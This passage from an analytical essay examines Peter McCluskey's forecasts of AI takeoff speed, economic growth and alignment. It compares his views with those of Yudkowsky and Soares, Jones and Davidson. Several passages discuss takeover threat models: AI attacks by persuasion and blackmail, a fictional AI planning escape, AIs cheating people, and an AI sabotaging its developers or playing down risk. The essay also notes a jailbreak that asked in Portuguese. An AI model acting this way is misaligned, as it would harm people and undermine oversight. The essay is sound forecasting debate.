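Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose AI does 90% of research work 100 times faster, and the other 10%, such as waiting for experiments to finish, takes as long as before. The whole process takes 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109 of the original time, so it runs about nine times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than ten times faster. In 2013, McCluskey had made the same point about experiments, without the formula.

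The law always holds, but the share of slow work can change. Aschenbrenner reported that colleagues at AI laboratories thought better researchers could cut the computing needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10 by avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments. In the example above, if AI needed a third as much time for experiments, the overall speed-up would rise from 9 times to about 24 times.

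The takeoff forecast published with AI 2027 uses this kind of reasoning. For each stage between a superhuman coder and superintelligence, it estimates how long human researchers would need without AI help, then divides by the expected speed-up from AI. It puts the speed-up at 5 times for a superhuman coder, 25 times for an AI better than the best human researchers, and 250 times for one far beyond them. Amdahl's law easily allows a speed-up of 5 times, but 250 times requires that less than 0.4% of the original work still runs at its old speed. The disagreement between the one-year and three-year forecasts is about whether AI can keep removing bottlenecks until so little is left.

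The gap between the two forecasts may also be smaller than it looks, because very late dates have a large effect on a mean. The authors' range for superintelligence ran from three months to after 2100, which McCluskey thought appropriately wide. If they gave a 5% chance to dates after 2100, that alone would add more than three years to their mean. The one-year figure describes the pace of their scenario, so it isn't directly comparable to his average.

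McCluskey also objected to a sudden jump in AI 2027, where an AI called Agent-4 "finally understands its own cognition" and gains many new abilities as a result. He expected a significant period in which AIs would only partially understand their own workings. During that period, an AI could make some improvements to itself and learn from them before making others, so its abilities would grow more smoothly.

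He also doubted that a lead of a few months would be decisive. In the scenario, only two projects matter because all the others are at least three months behind. He gave this about a 20% chance and expected three to six projects to matter. Three months is a quarter of a one-year takeoff but only a twelfth of a three-year one, so a small lead is less valuable under his slower forecast. McCluskey said he had no good way to predict how large a lead would be decisive. In cases such as Cortés's conquest of the Aztecs, he thought accumulated knowledge had probably mattered more than differences in intelligence.

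### Robots and economic growth

By 2026 McCluskey's economic forecasts were among the most extreme of any experienced forecaster. In *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts*, he gave a median forecast of 32% annual US growth from 2030 to 2050, with a 10th percentile of 11% and a 90th percentile of 85%. Over twenty years, 11% annual growth would make the economy about 8 times larger, 32% about 260 times, and 85% about 220,000 times. He reasoned that population growth causes economic growth, and that human-level AI amounts to very rapid population growth. He also expected AI to spread faster than earlier technologies, because new companies staffed mostly by AIs could replace older ones that were slow to adopt it.

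His July 2026 post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* responds to Chad Jones, a Stanford economist who takes powerful AI seriously but expects much slower growth. Jones and Christopher Tonetti treat production as a fixed set of tasks, all of them necessary. Each year, machines have historically taken over about 2% of the tasks still done by people. The remaining human tasks are "weak links" that hold back everything else, because more of one task is a poor substitute for another. A factory with unlimited machine parts still can't ship more products if it has too few people to assemble them.

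Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, and Jones sets it at 0.2, which is low. A simplified version of the model shows what this implies. Suppose machines do every automated task at no cost, and workers move to the tasks that remain. If m is the share of tasks still done by people and σ is the elasticity, output is proportional to:

m^(−1/(1 − σ))

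With σ at 0.2, the exponent is −1.25. If m falls by 2% a year, output grows by only about 2.5% a year, even with perfect machines. For output to grow by 30% a year, m would have to fall by about 19% a year.

McCluskey accepted that weak links would hold growth back for as long as humans did them, but he disagreed with Jones about how long that would be. Jones expects some jobs to resist automation for decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom and caring for a confused patient with dementia through the night. McCluskey predicted that by about 2030 AI would be more productive than people at whichever of these tasks growth depends on. Once robots can do general labour as well as a typical person, m approaches zero and the elasticity between human and machine tasks stops mattering. Other limits, such as the supply of energy, then constrain growth.

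He expected robots so soon partly because he thought their software could already learn about as well as people and mainly needed more data and computing power. He thought the remaining problems were mostly ordinary hardware engineering. He also argued that Jones's historical trend had already broken. In his view, AI had crossed "an important threshold of general-purpose learning" about a decade earlier, when developers moved from systems that learned a single task to systems that could apply what they learned to other tasks. Most of the economic effects had yet to appear, and Jones's data ended between 2017 and 2023.

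McCluskey had played down thresholds in the debate over foom. This threshold still fits his view of takeoff because, by his own account, AI took more than ten years after crossing it to have much effect on economic data. It also resembles the acceleration he had considered in 2016.

| Forecast | Annual growth | Time for the economy to double |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's fastest case, by 2040 | 13% | 5.7 years |
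| McCluskey, by 2040 | at least 30% | 2.6 years or less |
| McCluskey, with the restrictions he expects | 30% to 60% | 1.5 to 2.6 years |
| AI-2040 scenario, 2033 to 2039 | a little over 80% | about 1.2 years |

The last two rows come from *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026), McCluskey's response to a newer scenario from the AI 2027 team. The team offered the scenario, in which treaties slow AI down, mainly as a plan. He thought their growth figure was high, but still more plausible than most forecasts of AI's effects. He expected robots to spread faster than the team did, with a large shock to employment most likely around 2031 if governments don't intervene. He added that an intelligence explosion "doesn't automatically go to the maximum feasible speed", since both people and AIs would have some influence over it.

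The robot forecast is the weakest part of this argument. McCluskey bases it partly on METR's measurements, claiming that the same pattern extends to physical tasks. But METR mostly tests software work, where an AI can easily practise millions of times and mistakes cause no physical damage. His record is another reason for caution. In 2018 he was far too optimistic about self-driving trucks, and driving is a much narrower job than general labour. If robots arrive ten years later than he expects, tasks that still need humans will keep limiting growth through the 2030s, much as Jones predicts.

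### How the forecasts compare with the latest evidence

Software progress has been faster than McCluskey expected. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published by METR in November 2026, measures the length of tasks that an AI can complete half the time, based on how long they take skilled humans. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. METR finds that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow tenfold in a year, to almost seven working weeks by late 2027.

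METR also finds that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Those people are not the world's best programmers, and the tasks are tidier than most real projects. Still, 2029 now looks late for a mildly superhuman coder, and the scenario's date of 2027 looks more reasonable than it did to many readers when the scenario came out.

The same results support McCluskey against most other forecasters. In February 2026 he put the chance of slow AI progress by the end of 2030 at only 3%, while superforecasters as a group put it at 45%. The survey's slow scenario included AI that could handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. A horizon of 27 hours on METR's tasks suggests that AI is already close to that level, four years early, although those tasks are not freelance jobs. His 2023 prediction about planning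 has also held up fairly well, since models that can write excellent code still struggle with projects lasting months, though they may not struggle for long if horizons keep doubling this fast.

His estimate of three years from a superhuman coder to superintelligence is harder to test. The best evidence so far comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). The company estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code that serves models to users.

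These uneven results fit Amdahl's law. If all of OpenAI's research consisted of tasks like these and agents did their 46% instantly, the research would still run less than twice as fast, because people would have to do the other 54%. But the share that agents can do doubled in seven months, so the bottleneck is shrinking quickly. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, McCluskey's three years could begin before the date he gave for a superhuman coder.

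## Where does he disagree with those who expect a sudden takeoff?

Yudkowsky and Soares no longer base their case on a sudden takeoff. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call very rapid self-improvement "decently likely" but say that their conclusion holds without it. They think that AIs that keep getting better at predicting and steering the world will eventually surpass people, and that it matters little how long this takes. McCluskey disagrees, arguing in *IABIED* that the speed of takeoff greatly affects how plausible their arguments are.

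McCluskey thinks a superintelligence that gained godlike powers within days of reaching human level could almost certainly conquer humanity. He thinks AI probably couldn't if it took a decade to become clearly, but not dramatically, smarter than any human at every task. The AI in the slow case is also much weaker, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speed. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept his claim and ask what happens in the following decade. McCluskey's answer depends on what people and other AIs do with the extra time.

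### What the extra time allows

McCluskey complains that Yudkowsky and Soares write as if being smarter than any human were the same as being smarter than humanity collectively. He agrees that AI may well outclass the combined humanity of 2025 at some point in the 2030s. But the people who face that AI will have defences built with earlier AIs, which are themselves smarter than any single person. He expects it to be "a close call" whether those defences improve fast enough. In a takeoff of days, nobody would have time to build defences with the earlier AIs.

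This assumes that the defenders' AIs are on the defenders' side. If developers train them in similar ways, they may all share the same flaw. In *If Anyone Builds It* (2025), his review of the book for general readers, McCluskey also accepts that an AI attack would be unusually hard to defend against. He expects it would combine fairly ordinary methods, such as persuasion, blackmail and control of drone swarms, using evidence too complex for a human mind to follow.

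The speed of takeoff also affects whether AIs would keep their promises. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people are honest partly because a dislike of cheating was easier to evolve than a habit of keeping only advantageous deals. An AI has no such history. Their argument convinced McCluskey that he had been "thoughtlessly overconfident" about making deals with AIs, and he is now mildly pessimistic. But he thinks human honour is mostly cultural, so AIs might learn some of it from their training data, and he thinks incentives matter even more. After a sudden takeoff, one AI would probably have a decisive advantage and no need for a good reputation. After a fairly slow takeoff, an AI might have to trade with many others of similar strength, and it would lose partners if it broke its word.

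He expects takeoff to be fast enough that Yudkowsky and Soares may be right about promises, though he has trouble respecting anyone who is more than 80% sure. Even if takeoff is slow, his argument has a gap, because AIs could deal honestly with one another and still cheat people unless the AIs whose trust matters care how people are treated. In July 2026 he was still asking on his Bayesian Investor Blog whether the AIs of 2035 would have enough continuity for a promise to mean anything.

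McCluskey quantifies the effect of takeoff speed only for fire alarms, which are events alarming enough to make governments or companies take AI risk more seriously. In *IABIED* he gives a better than 50% chance that one will significantly alter AI policy, but says he would put it at about 5% if he believed in MIRI's version of foom.

McCluskey had tried to imagine such alarms in *AI Fire Alarm Scenarios*, which he posted in December 2021. His definition there was narrower. An alarm was roughly anything that made 90% of AI researchers sound more worried than Brian Christian, the author of a popular book on AI safety, then did. He gave a probability for each scenario and said that he had no plans to defend the numbers. These were the likelier ones:

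| Scenario | Genuine alarm | False or missed alarm |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistants or AI employees cause scandals, for instance by embezzling | 30% | 30% |
| Investors put billions into brand-new AI companies | 20% | 15% |
| One company spends about $100 billion on computing in a year | 20% | 10% |
| Leading researchers agree that AI is a near-term danger | 15% | not given |
| Self-rewriting malware causes major damage | 10% | 60% |

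The scenarios overlap, so the figures don't add up to 100%. He gave a further 25% chance that there would be neither an alarm nor an interesting story about what had prevented one. He thought people would mostly blame malware on whoever wrote it, and so learn little about AI.

Most of these events could happen while AI is still below human level, so they depend more on how gradually AI improves up to that point than on how long takeoff lasts afterwards. Years of visible progress followed by a takeoff of a few weeks could still set off several of them. His 5% therefore fits a system that a small group builds with little warning, but is probably too low for other kinds of fast takeoff.

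Less than three years after the post, a commenter found that several of its more ordinary scenarios had nearly happened. Industry leaders had signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI, and a new company had raised $1 billion with essentially no product. But the commenter saw an almost random connection between the warnings and people's responses. That is a problem for McCluskey's argument, because a slow takeoff helps only if people act on the warnings. In July 2026, McCluskey thought the alarms were growing at roughly the rate needed to scare governments into an agreement, but he had little confidence in this.

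### Why a gradual takeoff might still be deadly

Yudkowsky and Soares still expect thresholds, and they argue that smooth progress can cross one. In a nuclear chain reaction, the number of new neutrons each neutron produces can rise smoothly from just below one to just above it. After a thousand generations, a reaction has almost died out if that number is 0.99, but is about 21,000 times its original size if the number is 1.01. Similarly, they say, human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains but gradually became three or four times larger.

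McCluskey's earlier answer was that accumulated culture explains most of that difference. Language models also provide some evidence, since by Yudkowsky and Soares's own rough figures they grew a thousandfold in about four years, and their abilities improved greatly without a takeoff. That doesn't rule out a later threshold, and Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody knows where one might be. They treat this uncertainty mainly as a reason to act soon. Our ancestors took millions of years to get halfway to the moon and two days to finish the trip, so anyone who waited for the halfway point would have had almost no time left.

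They have a different argument for the danger of a gradual takeoff. People can learn from the mistakes of an AI too weak to take over the world, but not from those of one strong enough to succeed, so whatever they learn from weaker AIs has to work the first time on a stronger one. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book on LessWrong, accepts that a failed takeover by a weaker AI might be informative, but denies that it would give anyone real experience with AIs that could win. A slower takeoff would make the gap in strength smaller at any given moment, but people would still have to go from AIs that can't take over to AIs that can.

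The book gives a real example of a safeguard that failed to carry over from one language to another. AI companies trained their chatbots, in English, to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes. In 2024, users could still get around this by asking in Portuguese, so the failure didn't require a sudden jump in AI ability.

Clara Collier raised much the same objection as McCluskey in a book review for the magazine *Asterisk*. *More Was Possible* (2025) argued that without "some radical discontinuity" it is hard to believe either that doom is certain or that every attempt to prevent it must fail. The LessWrong discussion that followed was largely about Sable, the AI in the book's fictional scenario, which thinks for sixteen hours overnight and begins to plan its escape. Defenders of the book answered that earlier AIs in the story had had similar thoughts, and that Sable was just better at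 acting on them. Collier replied that, if so, what people had learned from controlling the earlier AIs should be of some use against Sable.

How much practice a slow takeoff provides depends on when AIs start to resist. If they try and fail for years, developers can test remedies on real cases, but people may learn little about the danger if AIs behave well until they are strong enough to win. Nobody knows which is more likely, so a gradual takeoff improves the odds but doesn't ensure safety. This fits McCluskey's prediction that the book will look overconfident but not foolish. He agrees that the risk would be unacceptably high if people built superintelligence with no help from AI, but he thinks they will probably have help from almost superhuman AIs.

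### The charge of an older paradigm

McCluskey suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a sudden takeoff more than they realise. They used to argue from what he calls the MIRI paradigm, in which takeoff is sudden and an AI's values form a utility function, a single consistent ranking of outcomes. They wrote their book for readers with other assumptions, but to him they still sound as if they are thinking within that paradigm. He expects the AIs of the most dangerous period to have a jumble of conflicting goals, as people and current AIs do. An AI might become consistent as it approached godlike rationality, but in a gradual takeoff the danger would come before that.

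He sees the same problem in how they judge progress on alignment, the work of giving AIs the goals that people intend. They say researchers have made only a little progress on the underlying science in seventy years. McCluskey compares this judgment to Hanson's extrapolation from expert estimates. Researchers at a conference on reasoning under uncertainty had told Hanson that their field had covered about 5% to 10% of the distance to human level in twenty years, and that progress had not sped up. At that rate, reaching human level would take 200 to 400 years in total, and Hanson concluded that at least a century remained.

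Researchers working on neural networks mostly went to a different conference, and around that time they were noticing much faster progress. McCluskey thinks Hanson was probably right about the research he asked about, but that it wasn't the research that led to modern AI. He suspects Yudkowsky and Soares are making a similar mistake about safety. They seem to want more advances like logical induction, a MIRI theory of how to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. He guesses such work has little to do with making real AIs safe.

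The comparison shows how experts can misjudge progress by looking in the wrong place, but it doesn't show that a workable approach to alignment exists. Skeptics accepted neural networks because they worked, whereas no alignment method has yet been shown to work on a superintelligence. McCluskey believes that safety research is roughly where AI was between 2000 and 2010, with most of the basic ideas known but little evidence about which are best. AI took another ten to twenty years to produce powerful language models. He estimates that superintelligence will arrive in about 2032, so safety research would have to move considerably faster than AI did to be ready by then.

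He also objects to the book's comparison of AI developers with alchemists, who failed because they knew no nuclear physics. He thinks the problem is more like building an army that won't stage a coup. Tests can show that soldiers usually obey civilian leaders, but the hard part is knowing whether they still will in an unfamiliar situation. In the LessWrong comments on *IABIED*, one reader accused him of assuming what he needed to prove. The reader argued that anyone who could make an AI as dependable as a good soldier, and able to tell when to refuse an illegal order, would already have solved alignment. McCluskey replied that he was only describing how solutions might differ from what MIRI is looking for. The reader had a point, because AIs lack the human nature that soldiers share with the people they protect.

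Another exchange was about McCluskey's proposal for using the time before superintelligence. He wants companies to build AIs that are superhuman at prediction but have little desire to do anything else, then use them to judge which approaches to AI are safe. A commenter answered that such an AI becomes an agent as soon as somebody tells it to predict what would achieve a goal and "then do that thing". McCluskey said he would leave out that last step, but the commenter doubted that anyone would. The proposal therefore depends on companies choosing not to build something useful and profitable, and on a takeoff slow enough for the predictions to matter.

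### Can people and AIs choose the speed?

MIRI's introduction to the dangers of AI, *The Problem*, says that AI with human-level generality is likely to lead quickly to superintelligence. In *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025), McCluskey agrees if "likely" or "quickly" is meant weakly, but he doesn't accept the hint that this is close to inevitable. He predicts that halting AI development will become easier as AI reaches human level, and for a little while afterwards.

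One reason he disagrees involves public opinion. He attributes at least half the difficulty of slowing AI to voters and politicians who think AI is mostly hype. He is about 85% confident that an AI will be able to convince most voters that AI is a bigger concern than nuclear weapons before any AI can conquer the world.

His other reason is that the AIs may object. An AI about as capable as Elon Musk would understand the risks of building a smarter one, with better evidence than anyone has today. Even if it didn't share human goals, it might worry that the smarter AI wouldn't share its own, and so warn the developers or sabotage their work. McCluskey wants a law requiring AI companies to ask their best AIs regularly how risky the next one would be. This is also why he didn't want a final decision on a shutdown in 2025. He wanted governments to prepare for a possible one in about 2027. He thought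 a shutdown would have roughly a 30% chance of being politically feasible at that point, and that AIs could give better advice and help enforce it.

Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody can trust such AIs until alignment is solved. McCluskey answers that people can trust different AIs with different things, as they do with one another. His argument about self-interest works best for an AI that doesn't know how to give a successor its own goals, because one that knew how would have a motive to play down the danger.

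McCluskey writes in *IABIED* that the speed of takeoff depends on whether developers are racing and on whether AIs recommend slowing down at key points. If he is right, companies and governments can partly choose that speed, and his forecast of about three years from a superhuman coder to superintelligence is partly a prediction of their choices. A race would make it hard for any of them to slow down alone.

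His 2026 disagreement with Tom Davidson concerns what happens when an agreement to slow down fails. Davidson was responding to Plan A, the treaty proposal in AI-2040, which would pause improvements in AI software from about 2030 while letting the supply of computing power keep growing. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Davidson compares this to keeping a fire outside a city while filling the city with dry wood. The plan's designers estimate that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Applied to an explosion that would otherwise take a year, that gives:

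| Year the deal fails | Growth in computing power | Speed-up | Length of the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | about 100 times | 25 times | about two weeks |
| 2040 | about 10,000 times | about 600 times | less than a day |

A project that broke the treaty could also immediately use any powerful algorithms that had been banned. Davidson concedes that this hardly matters if disaster was almost certain anyway. It matters most if a shortage of computing power would otherwise have prevented an explosion, keeping the risk to about 10%. Davidson leans towards starting with the reverse plan, which stops the growth of hardware and lets software improve slowly. The drawback is that larger models that reason in readable text are probably safer than small ones that don't.

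McCluskey replied on his Bayesian Investor Blog that it is "not at all clear" that the speed of an explosion is a major cause of risk. He expects the danger to depend on how much people know about alignment when the explosion starts. That knowledge should grow during the pause and offset at least some of the danger from extra speed. His point that people and AIs can influence the speed also applies here. He remained unsure how risky it would be to let computing power grow.

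Davidson's figures depend on the five-to-one estimate still holding after computing power has grown 10,000-fold, and on whoever breaks the deal going as fast as possible. McCluskey's reply depends on lessons from paused AIs applying to far stronger ones, an assumption Yudkowsky and Soares reject, and on a project reckless enough to break a treaty still using those lessons.

His reply also seems to conflict with *IABIED*, where he says that speed matters a lot. The two positions are consistent if the main benefit of a slow takeoff is time to learn about alignment, since a pause could provide that time beforehand. But he had also argued that a slow takeoff lets defenders keep up and leaves many AIs of similar strength. An explosion lasting a day would remove both advantages, however much people had already learned. Even a perfectly aligned superintelligence could then give whoever controlled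 it power over everyone else.

Plan A would let the United States and China destroy each other's data centres if either cheats. Davidson doubts they would, because each would lose its own data centres as well and might prefer to race. McCluskey wrote that he was having trouble working out how to analyse this part of the plan. His hope that people could slow an explosion is weakest once one country has cheated, since the deal would already have failed and both countries would be afraid of losing.
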